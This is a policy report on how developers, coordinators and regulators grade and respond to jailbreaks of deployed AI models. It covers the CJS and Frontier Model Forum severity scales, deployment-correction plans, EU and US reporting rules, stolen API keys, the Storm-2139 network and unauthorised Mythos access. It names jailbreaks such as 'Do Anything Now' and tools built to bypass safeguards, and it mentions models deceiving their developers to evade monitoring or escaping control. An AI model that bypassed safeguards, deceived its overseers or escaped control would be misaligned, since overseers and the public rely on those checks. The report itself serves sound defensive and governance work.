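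The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the US, has coordinated reports of software security problems since 1988. It passes each report to the affected companies and publishes an advisory after they have had time to respond, but it can't make a company agree that it has something to fix. One advisory, Cullen (2025), covers two jailbreaks reported by different researchers. Several companies changed their services to block them. CERT/CC notified DeepSeek on 6 March 2025. Three weeks later, DeepSeek replied that the model had invented the supposedly leaked internal information, and that the company considered the problem a traditional jailbreak. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first of the two jailbreaks.

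In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC's process. Outside researchers can use it to start in one place instead of seven. The project is at an early stage, and it too depends on developers choosing to respond.

A clearing house would create its own risks. Its collection of jailbreaks that still work would be worth stealing. A fixed period of secrecy also suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, since some copies of an open-weight model may never get the fix. If a jailbreak works on both kinds, the coordinator would have to choose between publishing while some copies are still vulnerable and staying silent indefinitely. These problems look manageable if the clearing house publishes general findings and restricts the prompts, much as Barton-Cooper did.

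### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A common way of grading jailbreaks would help with or without a clearing house. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Output that an expert must sift for the few useful results scores lower.
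- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

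The think tank CNAS (2026) describes an extremely broad jailbreak from the early days of ChatGPT, a prompt known as "Do Anything Now" that people could add to almost any forbidden request.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total falls into one of five bands: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a standard database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

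Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. For example, they may raise it for a single output that is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. This exception is necessary because a technique that finds only one flaw gets no points for breadth, however many computers have that flaw. The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from overruling an inconvenient total, but does less to stop it from giving low scores on the four axes.

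Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in logging software used worldwide. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored as severe because the attacker would have gained something unavailable elsewhere. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a level, because the assessor is making a new calculation against the tools now available.

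Measuring against existing tools is sensible, since blocking something that any scanner can do protects nobody. It also favours Anthropic in its dispute over Fable 5. Weaker models could reproduce the outputs in Amazon's report, so on Anthropic's reading the bypass would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. An official worried about what the same technique might produce on harder code would want to score those outputs instead. Both sides could use the scale's terms to argue their case, but the scale doesn't specify which outputs to test.

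Because the baseline moves, a developer can argue that a jailbreak of its own model gives attackers nothing new if they can already get the same help from a competitor with weak safeguards. When a jailbreak works on many models, every developer could say this about the others. The argument would be easy to make now, because FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold between developers.

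An earlier score works the other way round. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme run by Mozilla that covers many companies' models, uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.30 × *R* + 0.30 × *Q*)

*V* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models, *R* is the share of forbidden subjects it can be adapted to, and *Q* is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and gets answers of 80% quality, for a score of 6.95 out of 10. A jailbreak that works everywhere scores higher under 0DIN's system, but its spread could lower the capability gain on the CJS scale. 0DIN's approach suits a coordinator deciding how many companies to call, while the CJS approach is better for working out how much worse off the world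 is because a particular model failed.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released the first version of a similar framework. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring how serious a bypass of cybersecurity safeguards is. It has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes them as follows.

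| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target only | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

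The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds the results to reach a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on how far the other three components can lower or raise the rating. On the CJS scale, capability gain overrides the other components only when it is zero. A jailbreak that adds little capability can therefore still score higher for being easy and well known, which the Forum's ceiling is meant to prevent.

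Both frameworks use a baseline that changes as tools improve. The Forum is clearer that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usage policies and the ordinary ratings for software flaws. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its framework before then.

Both frameworks deal only with cyber attacks, so neither would have covered the most alarming part of Barton-Cooper's report, a screenshot about a chemical weapon. The cyber part of his jailbreak would probably score high on deployment, since a user only had to insert a question. It would also score fairly high on discovery, since he built it in an afternoon from published ideas. The capability gain would depend on which model he was testing and which baseline the assessor used.

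### Does a score tell a developer how fast to act?

Anthropic wants its scale to let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. That is a different purpose from deciding what to fix first, and people in software security have found severity scores to be a poor guide for that decision. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* examines the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and was a model for the CJS scale. For years, US government agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS score. The piece cites research that found choosing what to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a decision process that considers more than severity.

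A second system estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can give an organisation the same protection with about an eighth of the repair work. No comparable system exists for jailbreaks, and building one would require developers to share records of real attacks.

The Forum's scores show the difficulty. Take two invented jailbreaks, leaving aside any adjustment for the floor and ceiling:

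| | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Jailbreak B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

A trusted tester reported jailbreak A privately, and the logs contain no sign that anyone else has used it. A dozen accounts are using jailbreak B right now. Both have a total severity score of 7, but the developer should deal with B today, starting by suspending the accounts. The developer has more time to build a careful patch for A, as long as A stays private. But it shouldn't wait for A's score to rise before starting work, because if somebody posts A online, its discovery score will go from 0 to 3 overnight and its total from 7 to 10.

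The likelihood components help a little, since attackers are more likely to be using a technique that is public and easy. But these components only estimate what attackers could do, and the developer may be able to find evidence of actual attacks in its logs. The scores also leave out how long an attacker needs access before causing harm, which largely determines whether a fast patch is useful.

Assessors can raise a jailbreak's level on the CJS scale when it has no quick fix, but doing so doesn't speed up the patch.

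Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The developer may not know which of these a customer has built, so the customer has to assess part of the severity, and experience with CVSS suggests that most customers won't.

Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, because companies that rate flaws in their own products lack credibility. Its author helped found a competing scoring project at OWASP, a software-security organisation, so he also has a stake in who maintains the scale. Independent maintenance wouldn't add deadlines, though. The most useful addition to either framework would be a separate entry for evidence that a jailbreak is currently in use, with a deadline attached.

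## Plans and legal powers for restricting a deployed model

Once a developer knows how serious a jailbreak is, it has to decide what to do with the model. In *Deployment Corrections*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed that developers prepare for this decision before an emergency. They adapted methods that security teams use after computer break-ins. They use "deployment correction" to mean any restriction on a model already in use.

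The proposal gives two reasons why testing before release isn't enough. Testers miss some dangers, and people later find ways to make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools. The proposal applies only to hosted models.

### From blocking one user to switching the model off

The measures fall into five groups, and each depends on something the developer has to arrange beforehand.

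| Measure | Examples | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or keep access only for an approved list | Identity checks and a list of approved customers |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap prompts per hour or the number of applications | Exemptions for customers who can't safely be slowed down |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers, stop customers fine-tuning, shorten the text the model can handle | Working filters, and knowledge of whose software will break |
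| Restrict purposes | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from the web and other tools | A usage policy, and knowledge of what customers are doing |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Fallbacks, contract terms and someone with authority to decide |

A developer can combine restrictions, for example by letting only outside auditors fine-tune the model. A developer that hasn't prepared to apply a narrow restriction can end up imposing a broad one. The export-control directive of June 2026 led to a full shutdown of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality.

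A list of approved customers can also fail in the kind of emergency it was meant for. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to write jailbreaks faster than a company can patch them. The company considers keeping access for approved customers, but withdraws the model completely because it decides the attackers could hack those customers' accounts.

### Preparing to use the measures

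O'Brien and colleagues divide the process of restricting a deployed model into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Preparation includes setting thresholds that trigger a response. For biological weapons, they suggest acting on evidence that someone has used the model to design a new dangerous pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skills to design. The company would then call an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous generation of the model.

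A threshold is useful only if monitoring can detect what it is supposed to measure. In another scenario, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions, and the system shuts off most access when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. People see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because software handles the rest. Even if users mark every bad answer they see, they will mark only 1.5% of all answers when 15% are bad, and they won't reach the 3% limit until 30% are bad. A jailbreak would be even harder to catch this way, because the user who gets the harmful answer is satisfied with it.

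The plan must also say who may act. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic action where a human would be too slow, such as blocking instructions for designing a pathogen. For other decisions, they cite the example of Toyota's Andon cord, which any production worker can pull to stop the line. In the scenario with the unrelated answers, the chief executive and head of security are asleep, so the leader of the night security team consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

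Customers need a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. The paper proposes writing this requirement into contracts, along with the developer's right to restrict the model. Many service contracts guarantee a minimum uptime. Without an exception for emergencies, that guarantee could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too early. The developer should also know which customers to contact first. A company that runs a mental health service needs a direct warning and a replacement, while an email and a public notice may be enough for an individual subscriber.

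When carrying out its plan, the developer first contains the problem, perhaps by disabling one account, and then fixes the cause. Containment can fail, for example if a user has already circulated a pathogen design, but fixing the cause still stops others from getting the same help. The follow-up includes outside testing before the model returns to service and a review of why the original plan missed the problem.

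*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the range of measures and added that they depend on continuous logging and monitoring. Logging and monitoring will be harder when customers have zero data retention.

### What developers have adopted

By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks for assessing and managing severe risks from their models, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Incident response is becoming a standard part of these frameworks. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section on readiness for serious incidents in its framework template. California now requires large developers to outline their incident response systems in their published frameworks, according to Brookings.

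The clearest evidence of adoption is what developers said about their own models in 2026. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to higher-risk accounts, which combines user and capability restrictions. Anthropic used an approved list for Claude Mythos 5 and a fallback model for Fable 5.

Shutdown is harder to prepare for than milder measures because it costs the developer most. Customers may leave for a less cautious competitor and not return. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many customers could depend on either. They expected companies to hesitate more once other businesses had built products on a model. They suggested that developers could pool the losses from a withdrawal, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. In June 2026, a government order, rather than a threshold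 set by Anthropic, determined when Fable 5 went offline.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawing a product normally means stopping further supply, while recalling it also covers what customers already have. For a hosted model, the two are nearly the same because customers have nothing to return.

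The article uses the word "request", but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as a power to require action, with restriction, withdrawal or recall as the most extreme step. The Commission's AI Office also has milder powers to demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the provider to obey the law or reduce a risk.

Any measure under Article 93 must be "necessary and appropriate". For an order to reduce a risk, the Commission's evaluation of the model must also have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The article doesn't attach this second condition to withdrawal, although withdrawal is the harsher measure. A company fighting a withdrawal would presumably argue that it can't be necessary and appropriate if the evidence wouldn't even justify an order to reduce the risk.

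The article doesn't require that anyone has already been harmed. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could therefore justify action before anyone used it. A narrow bypass like the one in Amazon's report probably couldn't justify withdrawing the model. One customer's stolen key would be a weak case, since the provider can revoke it. The theft of a model's weights could justify an order to improve security, but withdrawing the hosted model wouldn't affect the stolen copy.

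The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. This could let a developer keep its model on the market. It would have suited the Fable 5 dispute, which ended in negotiated commitments. But the article sets no deadline for these steps, so a jailbreak could spread during the talks.

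### Reporting deadlines in the EU

The EU Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that sign the Code must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved in a serious incident:

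- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

Reporting requires only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident. The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

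The deadline for reporting a theft of weights is shorter than for a death, which makes sense if the purpose is to limit further harm. The Code's definition also includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, so a company can't wait for proof that the intruder took a copy. A stolen API key gives access to the model's answers but not to its weights, so the theft alone probably doesn't count. It would if the thief used the key for a serious cyberattack.

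A jailbreak that has caused no known harm is at most a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no deadline of their own and appear in the reports only as patterns connected to an incident that did happen. The law firm Latham & Watkins considers the criteria for reporting serious incidents an open question, so companies will have some room to interpret borderline cases.

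### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish information and report the worst incidents, but neither has an equivalent of Article 93. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is very similar to California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The amended bill published by the New York State Senate covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

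- Someone accesses, alters or copies the weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this don't count.

Only the last can happen without anyone being harmed, so before any damage occurs, a developer may have to report that its model tricked it, but not that a person tricked the model.

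A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a criminal personally directs a jailbroken model may therefore fall outside the definition, no matter how much damage it does.

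The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model. Anthropic's argument that other models could match the Fable 5 bypass would therefore not help a developer qualify for this exemption.

California's definition also focuses on harm. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the examples of harm from unauthorised access to weights and from losing control of an AI agent. California's reporting section, published by CounselStack, gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical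 injury. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, on the New York State Senate's website, presents the state's shorter deadline as an important improvement on California's.

The table applies these rules to the problems a developer is most likely to face.

| Event | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, no proven harm | No separate report | No report | No report |
| Stolen API key | Only if a serious incident follows | Only if catastrophic harm follows | Only if catastrophic harm follows |
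| Copied weights, nobody hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| Copied weights, someone injured | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

The biggest difference is in the third row. Under the two state laws, a developer could have the weights of its best model stolen and not have to file an incident report until someone was hurt, by which time the thief could have copied the weights many times.

Events in June 2026 moved faster than even New York's reporting deadline. Amazon's finding reached the White House on 11 June, and Fable 5 was offline the next day. If the bypass had been reportable and the clock had started on 11 June, a report would have been due on 14 June in New York and on 26 June in California, two weeks after the model went offline.

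### A duty to report is not a duty to fix

A company can meet all these deadlines without fixing the weakness. Under the EU Code, the company reports "what, if anything" it has done or intends to do about an incident. If it does nothing, the incident stays unresolved, and the company must send the AI Office another report every four weeks. The state agencies must review the reports they receive, but the reporting rules don't require the developer to patch, restrict or withdraw anything. These reports are also exempt from public records laws, so customers may learn about an incident only through an anonymised annual summary.

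The version of New York's AI law that the State Senate passed in 2025 would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), but the amended law has no such ban. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection has some merit, because a developer can't easily tell in advance which risks a court would consider unreasonable.

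Large developers still have an indirect duty. They must publish a framework that explains how they will respond to critical safety incidents, and New York can fine them for breaking it, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law could therefore encourage vague promises, because a company that promises to restrict a model within a day of finding a severe jailbreak takes on a legal risk that it could almost entirely avoid by promising only to "respond appropriately."

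The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to add safeguards when they decide that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. Safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaks. A jailbreak can therefore oblige a company to reassess and fix the model even if nobody has to report it. Letting each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk weakens the requirement.

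The Code also lets independent evaluators publish their findings if they follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, or longer if publication would materially increase the risk. This doesn't force the company to fix the problem, but it gives the company a good reason to have a fix ready by then.

### How low should the threshold be?

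The case for acting before anyone proves harm is that some harm, such as the spread of a pathogen design, can't be reversed. Developers who wait for injuries also waste the warning that a harmless jailbreak gives them. The EU Code endorses precaution where the science is too incomplete for a full assessment, as it is for most predictions about what a jailbroken model will lead to.

However, every model can probably be jailbroken, so a rule requiring developers to withdraw any such model could apply to all of them. O'Brien and colleagues warned that withdrawing a model could cause deaths or serious economic damage in some industries. Some users would also move to a model with weaker safeguards.

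These objections apply much more to a low threshold for withdrawal than to one for reporting. A confidential report takes nothing away from users. The main risk is that an agency flooded with reports of trivial jailbreaks may stop reading them carefully, a problem security teams call alert fatigue. O'Brien and colleagues suggested matching the threshold to the response, with a low one for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. Regulators could do the same, and could use the draft severity scales to screen out trivial cases.

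Under that approach, a developer would have a few days to report any stolen weights, and any universal jailbreak that gives serious help with weapons or major cyberattacks, even if no one has been harmed yet. The model would be withdrawn only if the possible harm is irreversible and no narrower restriction would stop it in time. New York may be able to try the reporting rule without passing another law, since its new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements when it writes the regulations for the RAISE Act.

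## Revoking stolen keys and fraudulent accounts

When a thief uses a customer's API key, the developer can usually cancel that key and leave the model running for every other customer. It is harder to find out which keys have been stolen, and a thief who loses one key may have others. Likewise, whoever opened a fraudulent account can open another after the developer bans it.

### How a key works

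Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, is a convenient example because Microsoft has had to explain its keys to a court. Customers of its Azure OpenAI Service use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), part of a lawsuit over stolen keys, describes most of the process:

1. The customer opens an account, gives a name, location and contact details, and accepts the terms. Microsoft also limits Azure OpenAI to customers who meet its criteria.
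2. The customer sets up the service and gets a key, a string of 52 random letters and digits, which it can look up on Azure's management website.
3. The customer puts the key into its own software, which attaches the key to every request.
4. Azure checks that the key is valid before it runs the model, and charges the customer for the use.
5. To revoke the key, the customer or Microsoft generates a new one and the old one stops working. The customer then has to install the new key wherever it used the old one.

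A string of that length has more than 10⁸⁰ possible values, so nobody will guess one. Thieves instead look for keys that customers have left exposed. Programmers sometimes publish code that contains a key, and thieves run software that searches public code for keys. Thieves also steal keys from companies' systems during data breaches.

A thief with a working Azure key gets any special permissions the customer had. Microsoft lets some trusted customers control their own content filters. It also lets approved customers with confidential data turn off abuse monitoring. Microsoft normally keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but it stores none for customers without monitoring, so a thief using one of their keys would leave no conversations for investigators to read.

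Developers can easily replace an API key because it is only an entry in a database, whereas a key built into a chip is much harder to replace.

### What slows revocation

A large service runs on servers in many places, and looking up every key in a central database would slow down each request. Servers therefore often store the result of a recent check, called a cached permission, and reuse it for a while. If a server checks a key at noon and keeps the result for ten minutes, a key revoked at 12:01 can still work there until 12:10. Ten minutes is short compared with the weeks a thief may already have had the key, but it is long enough to get another dangerous answer from the model.

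Customers often delay revocation longer than the servers do. A company may use the same key for its website, its internal tools and several programmers' laptops. Revoking the key breaks all of them, so the company first has to find every place that uses it. Some services issue two keys, which lets a customer move its software to the new one before cancelling the old one. This works well for routine replacement, but after a theft, the thief can keep using the old key during the changeover. A company that gives each program its own key can cancel the stolen one immediately and also learns which program leaked it.

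Resellers make it harder to tell a thief from honest users. Suppose a company builds a writing tool on a hosted model and sends all its users' requests with one key. If a thief takes over one user's account, the model's developer sees only the company's key. Revoking it would cut off all the tool's users, so the developer has to ask the company to find the stolen account. An unauthorised reseller is unlikely to help. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers to rent out or sublicense its products without permission, but that doesn't stop someone who is using another customer's key.

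Customers can also buy access to a model through a cloud company, which issues the credentials. The developer may notice the misuse, but only the cloud company can revoke the credentials. If a group has stolen keys issued by several cloud companies, each company can revoke only the keys it issued.

### Temporary credentials and narrower permissions

Microsoft advises customers with live products to use Entra ID, its identity service, instead of API keys, or at least to replace their keys regularly. Entra ID gives a customer's software a temporary credential called an access token, and the software requests a new one when it expires.

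A stolen API key works until somebody revokes it, while a stolen token that lasts an hour works for at most an hour. This limit protects the customer only if the thief can't get more tokens. Someone who has stolen the password used to get them, or who controls the computer that requests them, can keep renewing. Tokens can also be harder to cancel early than keys. Many services accept any token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired, without checking a central list, so a stolen token keeps working on those services until it expires.

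Permissions for individual models limit what a thief can do while a stolen key still works. A company that runs a text chatbot doesn't need image generation, so its key shouldn't allow it, and a thief who wants images would have to find another key. The developer can also withdraw one model from a suspicious account while the customer's other services keep running. A request for a model the key doesn't cover is a useful warning, because the customer's own software has no reason to send one. These permissions require more administration, since somebody has to decide which models each program needs and revise the list whenever a new model comes out.

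### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that used keys stolen from Microsoft's customers to resell access to Azure OpenAI's image generator. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members built tools to bypass the safeguards, others sold access to the tools, and users made images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented. The claims here about the group's conduct are allegations by Microsoft, which is suing its members, and not a court's findings.

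#### Detection

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content, and after investigating, it concluded that the keys were stolen. Microsoft discovered the theft because of the prohibited content, and might have taken much longer to notice if the thieves had generated only permitted content. The court papers offer some support for this. When Microsoft amended its complaint seven months later, it described three of the alleged users as newly discovered. They had accessed the service unlawfully but didn't appear to have made anything that broke its content rules.

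The customers could also have noticed the theft, because the thieves were spending their money. A small company would probably spot a sudden jump in its bill, but a large one that already pays for millions of requests might not.

Microsoft doesn't know how the group got all of the keys. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group's software exploited credentials collected from public websites. According to the complaint, at least one defendant had also been active on a site where people trade data from breaches.

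#### Revocation

Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that the company revoked the group's access "upon discovery". In the complaint, however, Microsoft alleged that the scheme ran continuously from at least July to September 2024, with fraudulent requests from 26 July to at least 17 September, a span of 53 days. It said the stolen credentials would have stayed in use after September if it hadn't invalidated and replaced them.

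Both accounts can be true if Microsoft cancelled keys as it found them while the group moved on to others. Slides on the case, apparently from Microsoft and hosted by the National Conference of State Legislatures, give 379 as the number of compromised keys the company replaced. A group with that many keys could lose seven a day and still have some left after 53 days. The important figure is how long Microsoft took to find the last working key, which no public source gives.

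Microsoft also notified the affected customers, strengthened the safeguards, and added new alerts and internal checks for fraud. Notifying the customers was essential because their own software would have stopped working once the old keys were revoked. It also gave them a chance to find the leak, since a new key placed in the same published code would soon be stolen too.

#### The lawsuit

Revoking the keys left the group able to use new ones, and Microsoft warned the court that the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more stolen credentials. It also alleged that they kept sending communications as part of the scheme until at least January 2025, although the filing has the placeholder "DATE" instead of the exact day.

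Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case in the federal court for eastern Virginia, under Judge Michael Nachmanoff. The claims include computer fraud, getting around copyright protections, trademark violations and racketeering. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* cites a spokesperson who said this let the company redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators. Microsoft also got faster access to evidence from other companies and an order to preserve it.

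The seizure disrupted the group in a way that cancelling keys couldn't. When the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, members began guessing which of them Microsoft had identified. Some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others apparently emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One sender claimed that a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users, but may have wanted to make a rival look worse.

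In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in several countries.

Microsoft also sought damages. For one of its copyright claims, it asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Collecting that from someone in Iran would be difficult, so the seized website and the names were probably worth more to Microsoft than the damages.

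It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit achieved beyond that. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* claims that the action cut off the group's revenue, but gives no figures for sales of stolen access before and after. Microsoft also could not protect other companies' customers. It alleged that one defendant had adapted the group's software for Google's cloud and had what appeared to be stolen Google credentials, which only Google could revoke.

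### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026. It offered the model only to partners in Project Glasswing because of the model's hacking abilities. On 21 April, Bloomberg News reported that a few outsiders had been using it since launch day.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The users belonged to a private Discord channel where people gather information about unreleased AI models. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for others. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped them get in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.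 The group reportedly said it was curious about the model, and Bloomberg reported that the group had not used it for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning a system run by an outside supplier. It had found no evidence that the activity had reached its core systems or spread beyond that supplier. It didn't confirm the launch-day date, the guessed address or the group's motives. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, wrote on 22 April that the investigation was continuing and the full extent of the access was unclear.

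The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it could use the model while the journalists were watching. They are weaker evidence of when the access began, and no demonstration could prove that nobody in the group had ever used the model for an attack.

Bloomberg reported that the group still had access two weeks after the launch. If the group gained access on launch day, as it claimed, the exposure lasted at least 14 days. In the parts of its statement quoted in these news reports, Anthropic doesn't mention cutting off anyone's access.

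Anthropic's statement refers to "a report claiming" access, which suggests that the company may have learned of the access from journalists. If so, this would be the same monitoring gap that helped some of Storm-2139's users. Monitoring that looks for harmful requests can miss an unauthorised person whose requests are harmless. To catch such a person, the developer has to look for other signs, such as a contractor's account that is active at odd hours, connects from unfamiliar places or uses a model unrelated to the contractor's work.

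The guessed address also suggests that permissions may have failed. A web address isn't secret in the way a 52-character key is, so knowing it shouldn't be enough to use a model. If the group's account is accurate, the contractor's access seems to have worked for a model whose location nobody had given the group. Limiting that access to the models the contractor needed would have blocked the request, unless the contractor was supposed to work on Mythos. In that case the permission would have been legitimate, and only closer monitoring of the contractor's staff would have helped.

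How much Anthropic needed to revoke would depend on the same facts. It could cancel one employee's login, but members of the group might have copied other credentials from the supplier's system. Replacing every credential there would be safer but would interrupt the supplier's legitimate work. Changing the model's address would do little to stop people who had already worked out how Anthropic chooses addresses.

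David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 2,000 people have access and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 200 people, it is about 18%. Lindner also took the incident to mean that China already had access to the model, which goes well beyond the evidence about a few hobbyists and one supplier.

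### Accounts that come back

Someone who opens accounts under false names doesn't need to find a careless customer, as a key thief does, and can prepare replacement accounts before the developer bans any.

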